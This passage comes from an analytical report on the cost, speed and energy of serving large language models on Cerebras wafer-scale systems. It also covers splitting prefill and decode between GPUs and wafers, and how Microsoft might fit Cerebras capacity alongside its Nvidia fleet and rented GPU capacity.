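| Memory bandwidth | 600,000 |
| Arithmetic | 223,000 |
| Arithmetic, one layer's cores at a time | 85,000 |
| Links between 23 wafers, ignoring all other work | 8,700 |
| Measured on Kimi K2.6 | 981 |

At 981 tokens per second, each token takes about 1,020 microseconds. Subtracting 115 microseconds for the links leaves roughly 15 for each of 60 layers, close to the 12 that He and colleagues' results imply. This check is rough because Cerebras's service may use a different number of wafers or predict several tokens ahead, but it suggests that communication within the wafer accounts for most of the gap.

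The CS-4's shorter delay between wafers matters more for larger models. Cerebras says the system can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, 10 trillion weights would need 228 wafers. Links with a 5-microsecond delay would add 1,140 microseconds per token, which is over the limit of 1,000 microseconds per token needed for that speed. Links with a 2-microsecond delay would add 456 microseconds. The claimed speed is therefore possible by this arithmetic, but Cerebras labels it an extrapolation from internal tests.

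### Long contexts and many users

The KV caches share each wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory with the model's weights. Llama 3 70B needs 140 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes each. Four wafers hold 176 gigabytes, which leaves 36 for caches, enough for about ten users with 10,000 tokens of context each. The cache for a single user with 128,000 tokens would take 42.9 gigabytes, by Patel and Singh's calculation, and wouldn't fit.

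Coding assistants often have contexts this long because they send the model source files, instructions and records of earlier steps. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from popular coding tools and found a median input of roughly 96,000 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026.

Long contexts make it harder to keep a pipeline busy. To occupy *N* wafers, the operator needs at least *N* requests in progress, and every request brings its own cache. If each cache takes *c* gigabytes, a model with 1,000 gigabytes of weights fits only when

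44*N* ≥ 1,000 + *cN*, or *N* ≥ 1,000 ÷ (44 − *c*)

The size of *c* varies widely between models. DeepSeek V3, another open model, compresses keys and values together and stores about 0.07 megabytes per token, compared with 0.33 for Llama 3 70B. For each kind of cache, the table gives the smallest number of wafers that can hold a trillion-weight model and stay fully occupied.

| Context per request | Wafers with a compressed cache | Wafers with a Llama-style cache |
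|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 24 | 25 |
| 100,000 tokens | 28 | About 90 |
| 400,000 tokens | 63 | No number is enough |

When one request's cache is larger than a wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory, each added wafer adds less memory than the extra request needs. The operator then has to run fewer requests and leave wafers idle. Cache compression therefore helps Cerebras more than it helps a company using GPUs with plenty of HBM.

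Cerebras can move inactive caches to a separate server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory. Xie and colleagues estimate that moving a cache to or from the wafers takes several milliseconds. That delay may be acceptable while a user reads an answer or a coding tool runs a test, but it is far too long to repeat for every token.

The same paper compares Cerebras and Nvidia hardware for running DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights. In its example, a customer could have five of Nvidia's GB300 racks instead of 24 CS-3s. Each rack has 20 terabytes of HBM, enough for the whole model and more than 19 terabytes of caches. The CS-3s would be faster for each user, but the GPU racks could serve far more people.

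In May 2026, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public cloud had 120 billion weights. Cerebras had withdrawn Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the cost of serving them may have been the reason. Days later, Cerebras announced customer trials of Kimi K2.6, and by August it was serving GPT-5.6 Sol. The hardware can clearly run very large models, so the cost of running them is what matters to Microsoft.

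### Measured speeds on open models

Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, so the same model can be compared on different machines. Artificial Analysis sends each service a 10,000-token prompt and starts counting tokens per second once the first part of the answer arrives, so its output speed reflects decode and excludes the initial wait.

The most often tested model is gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put Cerebras at 1,652 tokens per second. The next fastest service, Eigen AI, reached 681, and Fireworks, which runs on GPUs, reached 615. "Low" refers to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

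In August, Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning set to high, at 1,647 tokens per second. SambaNova and Groq, which also make specialized chips, came next at 701 and 473, so every GPU service in the comparison was slower than 473. Microsoft's Azure took 6.0 seconds to begin its answer, including reasoning time, while Cerebras took 1.6. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists complete test tasks as taking 0.9 minutes on Cerebras and 3.8 on Azure. For this model, Cerebras was clearly faster than Microsoft's own service.

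The advantage is larger for Kimi K2.6. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on Cerebras in May, 6.7 times the fastest GPU cloud and 23 times the median. That puts the fastest GPU cloud at about 146 tokens per second and the median at about 43. The decode formula helps explain why the advantage is larger. Gpt-oss-120B has only about 5 billion active weights, so a GPU with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth could in theory reach about 1,600 tokens per second even at one byte per weight. Kimi has several times as many active weights, which slows GPUs more than it slows the wafers.

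Two research teams tested the hardware. With 4,096 tokens each of input and output, He and colleagues got 2,480 tokens per second from Llama 3 8B on a WSE-2 and 78 on an Nvidia A100 GPU. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on a CS-3 with few simultaneous requests and found that each token took about 23% as long as on an H100. They used Cerebras's released tools, which mainly support training, so the company's own service is probably faster.

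| Model | Year | Comparison | Cerebras's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (He and colleagues) | 2025 | WSE-2 and A100 | 32 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Golden and colleagues) | 2026 | CS-3 and H100 | 4.4 times |
| gpt-oss-120B, low reasoning | April 2026 | Cerebras and Fireworks services | 2.7 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | Cerebras and the fastest other GPU cloud | 6.7 times |

The first two rows compare individual processors, and a wafer has more than 50 times the silicon of a GPU. The other rows compare commercial services, which can each use any number of machines.

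Some services also run the model with less precise weights. Gao, Wang and Yu's *Token Arena* (2026) tested 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B. Six used compressed versions, which scored 5.5 points lower on average on one mathematics test, while Cerebras ran the model at full precision. Speeds, also measured with 10,000-token prompts, ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second. The top speed is almost certainly Cerebras's. It is close to the 3,000 that Cerebras claimed in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025), but well above Artificial Analysis's figure of about 1,650. Artificial Analysis got nearly the same result in April and August, so its figure is the safer one for 2026.

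Cerebras claims the CS-4 runs at "up to 30x" the speed of GPU systems. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* traces this to more than 4,400 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120B, which implies a GPU speed of about 147. The CS-4 would be about seven times as fast as Fireworks, which runs at 615 tokens per second. Both comparisons rely on Cerebras's own CS-4 figure.

### Cost per token

Fast tokens can still be expensive to produce. In the August comparison of gpt-oss-120B, Artificial Analysis found that CoreWeave had the lowest price, at $0.04 per million tokens, and that the highest price was nearly nine times that. Cerebras was the fastest service but not among the five cheapest. Prices include the seller's margin or discount, so they are only a loose guide to cost.

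GPUs are very cheap to run when speed matters less. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* estimates that an AMD GPU costs $0.011 per million tokens when each user gets 50 tokens per second. That estimate averages over prompt and output tokens, so it is lower than the cost of output tokens alone.

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts in a Cerebras CS-3 and its memory server cost about $450,000. The finished silicon wafer accounts for only about $20,000, excluding the custom masks, while the power and cooling equipment is expensive. Running a trillion-weight model on 23 systems would therefore require about $10.4 million of parts, or $295 an hour over four years.

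The cost per token then depends on how many people share the machines. One user at 1,000 tokens per second would generate 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $82 per million. With 23 users at that speed, the cost would fall to $3.60 per million. Running more than one request per wafer would lower it further, while electricity, buildings and Cerebras's profit would raise it. Microsoft would therefore want steady demand before committing to a lot of capacity, especially if it pays for idle machines.

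### Energy per token

Reading data from SRAM on the same chip takes much less energy than fetching it from outside memory. Communication also takes less energy, because connections on the wafer are nearly 100 times more energy-efficient per bit than links across a circuit board, according to an estimate by He and colleagues.

Much of this saving disappears when the wafer runs a whole language model. For a single large multiplication of the kind used in decode, He and colleagues found that the WSE-2 was 22 times as energy-efficient as an A100. For whole models, it was only 1.4 to 1.7 times as efficient, because many cores sat idle. In the larger multiplications typical of prefill, the wafer was about 70% less efficient than the GPU, which is one reason to pair it with another kind of chip.

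Golden and colleagues measured a working CS-3 and found that it drew its full rated power during decode, while Nvidia GPUs drew 50–60% of theirs. When idle, the CS-3 drew 80% of its rated power, compared with 20% for the GPUs. A CS-3 that is busy a third of the time therefore uses about 2.6 times as much energy per token as one that is always busy. According to Golden and colleagues, a CS-3 has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a 32-GPU H100 cluster.

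The number of requests processed at once, called the batch size, also matters. In Golden and colleagues' model of Llama 3.1 70B with long contexts, Cerebras had the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches, but GPUs and other chips overtook it as batches grew. Gao and colleagues estimate that the 19 gpt-oss-120B services use from 0.18 to 0.62 joules per token. They calculated these figures from the chips' rated power and assumptions about use, so the figures are weaker evidence than Golden and colleagues' measurements.

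Cerebras claims, based partly on projections, that the CS-4 will deliver up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. The new processor does about twice the work of the old one but apparently uses about twice the power, so it alone would improve efficiency very little. Most of the gain would have to come from other changes, such as moving prefill to different chips.

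## Dividing inference between two kinds of chip

Microsoft already has, or has ordered, large numbers of chips that could process prompts, so that the Cerebras wafers would only have to generate the answers. This split, called disaggregated inference, could change how much work Microsoft gets from each Cerebras system.

### Why the two stages suit different machines

Prefill and decode differ in how much arithmetic a processor does on each byte it fetches. Decoding for a single user takes two operations per one-byte weight, while prefilling a 10,000-token prompt takes 20,000.

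An Nvidia GB300 GPU has about 15 petaflops of compute and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so it can do roughly 1,900 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Prefill requires more operations per byte than that, so arithmetic limits its speed. Decode requires only about a thousandth of those 1,900 operations per byte for one user, and a few percent for a batch of 32 users. The WSE-3 can do only 0.74 operations per byte, which suits decode but leaves almost all of its bandwidth unused during prefill.

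Prefill on a wafer also takes more power than the same arithmetic on GPUs. A CS-3 does 15.6 petaflops on about 25 kilowatts. A rack of 72 GB300 GPUs does around 180 petaflops at the same 16-bit precision on about 140 kilowatts, which is about twice as much per kilowatt. At 8-bit precision, the GPUs' lead doubles.

Running both stages on one machine also causes delays, because a batch of long new prompts can hold up answers already streaming to other users. One remedy is chunked prefill, in which the software cuts a prompt into pieces and interleaves them with the decode steps. In theory, the arithmetic-heavy and memory-heavy work can then share the chip with little overhead. Doubleword's *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* explains that this works less well in practice because the processor has to reread the cache of all the earlier pieces each time it starts a new one.

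### One request on two machines

Suppose a coding assistant sends a model 100,000 tokens of source files and earlier steps, and needs a 500-token answer. The model has a trillion weights, 35 billion of which are active for each token. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes the software Cerebras supplies for such a request.

A routing program first picks a group of GPUs for prefill and a group of wafers for decode. Each group must hold the whole model. On the GPUs, an open-source program such as vLLM or SGLang runs the prompt through the model and fills the KV cache. Cerebras's KV Portal software then copies the cache to the wafers by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Each wafer needs only the cache entries for the layers it holds.

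The wafers then generate the answer one token at a time, and the routing program sends each token to the user as it appears. Meanwhile, the GPUs can start processing another user's prompt.

### What moving the cache costs

A single machine would not have to copy the cache at all. To see what the copying costs, assume 100 kilobytes of cache per token and a network link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, or 400 gigabits. Both numbers are illustrative. The prompt then produces 10 gigabytes of cache, which takes 0.2 seconds to send. Models with larger or smaller caches change the result in proportion:

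| Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Time over a 50 GB/s link |
|---|---|---|
| 70 KB (DeepSeek V3) | 7 GB | 0.14 s |
| 100 KB (assumed here) | 10 GB | 0.20 s |
| 330 KB (Llama 3 70B) | 33 GB | 0.66 s |

Some newer models need a smaller cache. Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion weights, has 93 layers, and 69 of them keep a small summary of fixed size instead of a key and a value for every token (Chieng, 2026, *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*). Only the other 24 layers produce a cache that grows with the prompt.

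The 0.2-second transfer matters more when the chips write the answer quickly. At 1,000 tokens per second, the wafers write the 500-token answer in half a second, so the transfer adds 40% to that time. At 50 tokens per second, the answer would take ten seconds and nobody would notice the delay. If the GPUs could write the answer themselves at 100 tokens per second, sending the cache to the wafers would still save time on any answer longer than about 22 tokens.

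Software can hide most of the delay by sending the cache in slices. The model finishes the cache for its first layer before it starts on the second, so the network can carry one layer's entries while the GPUs compute the next. In *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2*, Luu credits this method to Mooncake, a system for serving language models. In the example, prefill takes at least 0.7 seconds on four GPUs that each sustain 2.5 petaflops. With 60 layers, that is about 12 milliseconds of computing per layer, while each layer's slice takes 3.3 milliseconds to send. Each slice arrives before the next one is ready, so the user waits only for the last slice to be sent.

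This works badly when prefill is short but the cache is long, which is common with coding agents. An agent might add 2,000 tokens to a conversation of 98,000 that the GPUs have already processed. Prefill for the new tokens takes a few hundredths of a second at most, which is too short to hide the 0.2-second transfer of the full cache. Over 50 such steps, the delays would add up to nearly ten seconds. If the earlier entries are still on the wafers, or in the memory server beside them, only the 0.2 gigabytes of new entries has to cross the network, which takes 4 milliseconds. An operator therefore needs to send each step of a conversation back to the wafers that handled the previous one, or keep the old cache close by.

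Slicing also doesn't change the volume of traffic. A congested link or a busy set of wafers can use up the time that specialized hardware saves, as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points out.

### The designs with Amazon, AMD and Nvidia

Cerebras has announced designs with three chipmakers, all of which leave decode to the wafers.

| | Amazon | AMD | Nvidia |
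|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| Prefill hardware | Trainium 3 | Helios racks | GB300 racks |
| Connection | Amazon's EFA network | RDMA | RDMA over Ethernet |
| Availability | Bedrock, expected in the first quarter of 2027 | Cerebras's cloud, in production with AMD GPUs since November | Cerebras's cloud by the end of 2026; some customers' data centers already |
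| Claimed gain | Fivefold | Up to fivefold | Higher, with no figure |

Amazon (2026) announced its design on 13 March and expected to launch the service in "the next couple of months", but the launch date has since slipped by most of a year. Microsoft might face a similar wait if it fitted wafers into Azure, although it could now start from finished software.

Amazon has also built its own decode chip. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that the new system, now in limited preview, pairs Trainium3 with a chip that keeps its data in SRAM. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and peaks at 2,200 with the new chip. A cloud company can evidently buy wafers from Cerebras while developing a substitute, and Microsoft, which also designs chips, could do the same.

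Nvidia's design matters more for Azure because Microsoft has so many Nvidia GPUs. According to Nvidia, its Dynamo software coordinates the two stages, and operators can move GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes. Nvidia and Cerebras plan versions with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that the announcement included no benchmarks, power figures or customer names.

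### Where the fivefold figure comes from

All the fivefold claims compare a divided system with one that uses Cerebras hardware for both stages, rather than one that uses GPUs for both, which is the alternative Microsoft already has.

Cerebras and AMD also used different measures. Cerebras (2026) forecast that the Amazon design would provide five times the capacity for fast tokens "in the same hardware footprint". AMD (2026) claimed up to five times the tokens per second per watt. According to a footnote, that figure comes from modeling that AMD and Cerebras did in July 2026 for Kimi K2.6, at a comparable speed for each user.

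The best evidence is a Cerebras measurement from 14 November 2026. Cerebras switched a shared gpt-oss-120B service from CS-3s alone to AMD GPUs and CS-3s, and Talpade reports five times the throughput per megawatt with no loss of speed. The test used real customer traffic, so it is stronger evidence than a modeled estimate, but it covers one fairly small language model on one afternoon. Cerebras published only the ratio, so outsiders can't compare the result with a GPU service. Talpade identifies the GPUs as AMD Instinct but doesn't say whether they were in Helios racks.

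A simple formula shows what kind of traffic could produce such a gain. If prefill takes up a share *f* of the wafers' capacity, moving it elsewhere lets the same wafers produce more output by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

| Share of wafer capacity spent on prefill | Largest gain in output per wafer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

A fivefold gain therefore implies that prefill had been using about 80% of the wafers' capacity. If the GPUs drew a fifth of the new system's power, prefill's share would have to be 84% to give the same gain per megawatt. The formula leaves out other benefits, such as fewer interruptions to decode, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

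This can be true even though Amazon, in its announcement, describes decode as typically the larger part of inference time. One user's decode may last longer than the prefill, but it occupies only a few of the cores at any moment, and other users' requests can run at the same time. Prefill for a long prompt can keep whole wafers busy.

Microsoft could see a very different gain, depending on its traffic. Dividing the work would free a lot of wafer capacity if prompts are long and new and the answers are short, but little if a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens in response to a short question. The gain for coding agents is harder to predict because their prompts are long, but much of each one may already be in the cache.

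### When dividing the work wastes capacity

Work on GPU services gives some independent evidence that separating the stages helps. GeekRadar cites DistServe, a 2024 research system, which showed that separation can help a service meet its targets for both the initial wait and the speed of the answer. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* reports a similar result from a live service. After Cloudflare separated the stages, the 90th-percentile wait for the first token (the wait that nine in ten requests stay under) fell even as the number of requests rose.

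Splitting prefill and decode between machines can also make a service slower. Modular, which makes software for running AI models, reports in *prefill decode disaggregation* that performance fell by 20–30% in its tests when the workload was too small or the GPUs were poorly tuned for the arrangement. It also found that leaving prefill on the decode machine was often faster when prompts were short or most of the prompt was already in that machine's cache. These results show that the benefit depends on the traffic, but they don't predict its size on wafers, which are much worse at prefill than GPUs.

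The more general problem is deciding how many machines to assign to each stage, because the right split depends on what users send and can change overnight. If answers become twice as long while prompts stay the same, the wafers can finish only half as many requests, and half the prefill capacity sits idle. If prompts double in length instead, the wafers sit idle for part of the time. Cloudflare's engineers had to retune their system after a public launch because the mix of input and output had changed drastically.

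Idle wafers are worse than idle GPUs because wafers are expensive and draw most of their rated power even when idle, while idle GPUs draw little and an operator can give them other work. A sensible operator would therefore assign more GPUs to prefill than it expects to need, so that the wafers are rarely idle.

The minimum size of a decode system adds to the risk. Chieng calculates that Kimi K3 needs 59 wafers, or about 20 CS-4 racks, to answer even one request. In March 2026, Cerebras recommended dividing inference between two kinds of chip for "large, stable workloads" and said that using wafers for both stages was still ideal for customers whose mix of workloads changes.

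A hyperscaler can manage the balance better than most. Cerebras's managers argued on the first-quarter earnings call that a large cloud company can route each request to the hardware that suits it and leave less of its computing unused, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026). This is a sales argument, but a reasonable one, because Azure has enough traffic to send only the steady, suitable part to a divided system and leave the rest on GPUs.

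### What this could mean in Azure

Microsoft might use its own chips for prefill and Cerebras wafers for decode. In March, seven months before Microsoft signed, Cerebras's *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) named Azure among the clouds moving to divided inference, but gave no details. In November, a month after the signing, Talpade named four companies with early access to Cerebras's system, including Amazon but not Microsoft, although the list may be incomplete.

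Microsoft would have the hardware to divide inference this way. It has ordered Helios racks for Azure, the same kind that AMD and Cerebras chose for their design, and there is now a design for Nvidia's GB300 racks too. According to Zhitong Finance's transcript of the August earnings call, Feldman said that dividing inference could work with any GPU and would let owners of large GPU fleets get more from what they had already bought.

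Maia would take more work because Cerebras hasn't announced a design for it. But Cerebras offers a software kit for decode alone, which lets a partner supply its own prefill chips and routing program. The kit includes a simulated decode machine, so Microsoft's engineers could start testing before any wafers arrived. They would have to make Maia produce a cache that the wafers could read.

Any of these arrangements would affect where the wafers go. By the previous section's formula, a trillion-weight model with 10 gigabytes of cache per request needs at least 30 wafers to keep them all busy. If each wafer serves one user at 1,000 tokens per second and answers are 500 tokens long, the system finishes 60 requests a second. If no earlier caches were reused, prefill for those requests would need about 168 GPUs, a little over two racks, and the network would have to carry 600 gigabytes of cache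 a second.

That is practical inside one building but very expensive between distant sites. Cerebras's design for partners puts both kinds of machine on one local network. If Microsoft wants its own chips to do the prefill, it will almost certainly want the wafers in or beside its own data centers. If it is renting capacity at Cerebras's sites, Cerebras can supply the prefill GPUs, as it already does in its own cloud.

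## What Nvidia hardware and rented capacity supply

Microsoft's GPUs could handle prefill for Cerebras wafers, but the two also compete for Microsoft's budget. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest fleets of Nvidia hardware, some owned and some rented, and any plausible Cerebras contract is small by comparison.

### What Microsoft spends on chips

Microsoft's capital spending reached $45.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that roughly three-quarters of this, or about $34 billion, went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. For the same quarter of 2025, CIO Dive reported nearly $35 billion of capital spending, about half of it on short-lived assets. Spending on chips and similar equipment has almost doubled in a year, while spending on buildings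 and other long-lived assets has fallen from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Higher prices may explain part of the increase.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects capital spending of about $170 billion for calendar 2026, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Cerebras forecasts about $950 million of core revenue for the year, equal to about two days of Microsoft's capital spending. If Cerebras triples that revenue in 2027, the total from all its customers will be less than 2% of Microsoft's 2026 capital spending.

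The gap in capacity is just as wide. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts in January 2026 that the company had added nearly a gigawatt in one quarter. At the rate OpenAI pays, a $1 billion Cerebras contract would buy about 37 megawatts, or three to four days of that growth. A contract of that size could speed up one product but meet little of Microsoft's overall need for computing.

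Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of its chip spending goes to Nvidia, and the $34 billion also pays for CPUs, AMD's accelerators and Microsoft's own Maia chips. As an illustration, if Nvidia received half and a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs cost $4 million, Microsoft would have bought about 4,200 racks in the quarter, or about 300,000 GPUs. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs in all of 2024.

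The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which probably makes up most of what Microsoft installed in 2026. Microsoft put its first large GB300 cluster, with more than 4,600 GPUs, into service in October 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it had switched on a rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, in its labs.

### The GPUs Microsoft rents

Microsoft also rents Nvidia GPUs from specialist cloud companies, often called neoclouds. According to Bloomberg, it had committed about $60 billion to them by November 2025.

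Microsoft rents GPUs from companies such as IREN, a bitcoin miner that moved into AI computing. In November 2025 IREN agreed to provide GB300 GPUs at its site in Childress, Texas, for $9.7 billion over five years. It ordered the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, and Microsoft agreed to pay 20% of the contract's value in advance. IREN has to finish the building, connect the power and install the machines before it can earn the rest. Microsoft pays for IREN's profit and borrowing costs, but it gets GPUs without first finding a site of its own.

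The capacity is about 200 megawatts, so Microsoft pays roughly $9.7 million per megawatt per year. OpenAI pays Cerebras about $27 million per megawatt over the life of its contract. The annual rates would be equal if each megawatt served OpenAI for a little under three years. By this rough comparison, Cerebras's wafers are not dramatically more expensive to rent than GPUs for the same power, although the cost per token could be very different.

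The table lists the main rentals. Some contract values are public only because the supplier announced them.

| Supplier | What Microsoft agreed to rent | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | $17.4 billion of GPU capacity through 2031, with an option to reach $19.4 billion | Under review |
| IREN | $9.7 billion of GB300 capacity over five years | Under review; some capacity delayed to early 2027 |
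| Nscale | About 200,000 GB300 GPUs in Europe and the United States | Microsoft has left three projects and declined an expansion |
| Lambda | Tens of thousands of GPUs, in a contract worth billions of dollars | Under review |
| CoreWeave | Terms largely undisclosed; Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024 | Under review |
| Oracle | Older Nvidia GPUs, terms undisclosed | Microsoft is winding the rental down |

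The review became public in early November, about a month after Microsoft signed with Cerebras. Bloomberg and CNBC cited unnamed people, and CNBC reported that Microsoft had not decided which suppliers to drop. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft told CNBC only that it uses its own data centers, leased facilities and outside partners. *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026) summarizes CNBC's report as saying that Microsoft plans to concentrate on a few key suppliers while building more of its own capacity.

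Nscale, a British company, has lost the most so far. 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026) reports that Microsoft left three Nscale projects after becoming warier of late deliveries and rising costs. Microsoft also declined an option to more than double an existing rental in Texas, which could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026), which cites Reuters.

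Microsoft gave up the Oracle capacity because the hardware no longer met Microsoft's specifications, according to people quoted by Bloomberg in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Oracle said the rental had supported conversational searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft has therefore rented outside machines to run inference for its own products before, and it could use Cerebras machines the same way.

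As these contracts show, Microsoft often rents computing that it could afford to own, so renting from Cerebras isn't unusual in itself. But it signed with this new supplier while it was reconsidering most of its existing ones, which suggests that it wanted something the others couldn't provide.

### Chips, power and buildings

Microsoft's executives have described a shortage of capacity for more than a year. In October 2025, they planned to increase the company's AI capacity by more than 80% within the year and roughly double its data center footprint within two years, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Even so, Hood told analysts in January 2026 that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if Microsoft had given Azure customers all the GPUs it had recently installed rather than keeping some for its own products and research.

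*Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in July Microsoft was still allocating chips to Copilot before Azure customers. An accelerator that took over some of Copilot's work could therefore free GPUs for those customers, even if they didn't use the accelerator themselves.

In June 2026 Microsoft also turned to Amazon's cloud for extra capacity for GitHub, the software development platform it owns, because demand was straining GitHub's move to Azure, according to Hale (2026), in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*. This is good evidence that Microsoft will buy from a direct competitor when it runs short, but weaker evidence of a shortage of AI accelerators, because GitHub also needs many ordinary servers to store code and run tests.

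On the October 2026 earnings call, Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Capital spending was below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Hood said this was partly because third parties delivered capacity late. Late rentals can reduce capital spending because accounting rules treat some long leases as purchases, and Microsoft records these leases when the capacity becomes available. Microsoft also cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because of the delays, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

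The executives' comments suggest that the lack of finished, powered buildings was the tightest limit, at least until recently. Nadella said in a November 2025 podcast interview that Microsoft risked having chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings for them. The late deliveries of 2026 fit this account, since they involve whole sites. But Microsoft has nearly doubled its spending on short-lived assets, which suggests that it now has many more places to install chips, so buildings may no longer be the tightest limit.

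IREN blamed its delay on a customer's design revision and its own suppliers' schedules, without naming the customer. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment, which delayed some of the capacity until January or February 2027. Microsoft was apparently willing to wait for GPUs that met its needs, despite the shortage.

Azure has grown quickly despite the shortage. Its revenue rose 48% to $33.17 billion in the September quarter, about $850 million more than analysts had forecast, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports $677 billion in signed commercial contracts that the company has yet to fulfill, 73% more than a year earlier.

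### Whether long waits for GPUs help Cerebras

Feldman argued in November that long waits and higher prices for GPUs create an opening for Cerebras. Evidence from the wider market gives this some support. Oracle said in September that customers were renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% more than the original price, according to Deccan Chronicle. Computer hardware normally loses value quickly, so customers would be unlikely to pay more for old GPUs if they could easily get new ones. In July, Dominic Daninger of the systems integrator Nor-Tech also mentioned a global chip shortage when discussing AMD's deal with Microsoft (Harris, 2026, *AMD Expands Microsoft Foothold With New Azure AI Deal*).

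The argument is less convincing for Microsoft. As one of Nvidia's largest customers, it can probably get new GPUs sooner than most companies. It has also turned down GPU capacity. If it needed any accelerators it could get, it would have had good reason to keep Oracle's machines and take up Nscale's expansion.

Those refusals are compatible with the shortage. Oracle's GPUs might have been too old for large new models, and Nscale's sites might have opened too late or cost too much. Microsoft may have plenty of offers for 2028 and still be short of computing in early 2027, when it expects to start using Cerebras. Early delivery would then be worth paying for if Cerebras could deliver on time. However, Cerebras is also short of data centers.

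Cerebras is too small to fill a general shortage of computing capacity. Microsoft can get far more from AMD, whose Helios racks were due to start shipping in the second half of 2026 and will also run inference for frontier models. A shortage of GPUs may have made Microsoft more willing to try an unfamiliar processor, but Cerebras's speed better explains why Microsoft chose this one.

### Why Nvidia remains the default

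Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from software. Developers have used CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to write programs for its GPUs for almost two decades, and new models and research code usually run on Nvidia hardware first. To move a model to Cerebras, engineers must divide it among wafers, adapt its operations and check that the answers haven't changed. That work makes more sense for a model with heavy, steady use than for one Microsoft might replace in two months.

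Microsoft can also use the same GPUs for different kinds of work, and its executives call such a fleet "fungible." A rack can train a model one month and handle Copilot queries the next, or Azure can rent it to a customer. If a new model needs a larger KV cache, the operator can usually fit it into the rack's HBM by serving fewer people at once. Cerebras systems can train models too, but a cloud company that bought them for fast answers would have fewer other uses for them if demand fell.

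The fleet's flexibility has limits. GPUs from different generations vary in memory, networking and power use, and Microsoft found that the older ones it rented from Oracle no longer fit its needs. An owner can move such GPUs to less demanding work, while a company renting them can let the contract end, as Microsoft could with a short Cerebras rental.

Nvidia's strongest advantage is probably that Microsoft can resell the capacity. Many Azure customers rent virtual machines with GPUs and run their own software, some of which they would have to rewrite for a Cerebras wafer. Large AI companies buy capacity in the same way. According to Herrera, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, even if it doesn't use all the capacity. If a customer leaves, Microsoft can sell the GPU capacity to other AI companies.

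Nadella prefers many customers to a few enormous ones. On the October call he criticized growth that depends on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity," though Microsoft will still take large orders at the right price (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). A broad customer base favors hardware that almost any software can use.

Software compatibility matters much less when Azure sells the output of hosted models instead of virtual machines. Copilot users and customers who pay for a hosted model by the token don't need to know which chip runs it. Microsoft could run one of these services on Cerebras hardware without asking customers to change anything, so the company's wafers suit hosted models far better than virtual machines.

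### Nvidia's Groq-based system

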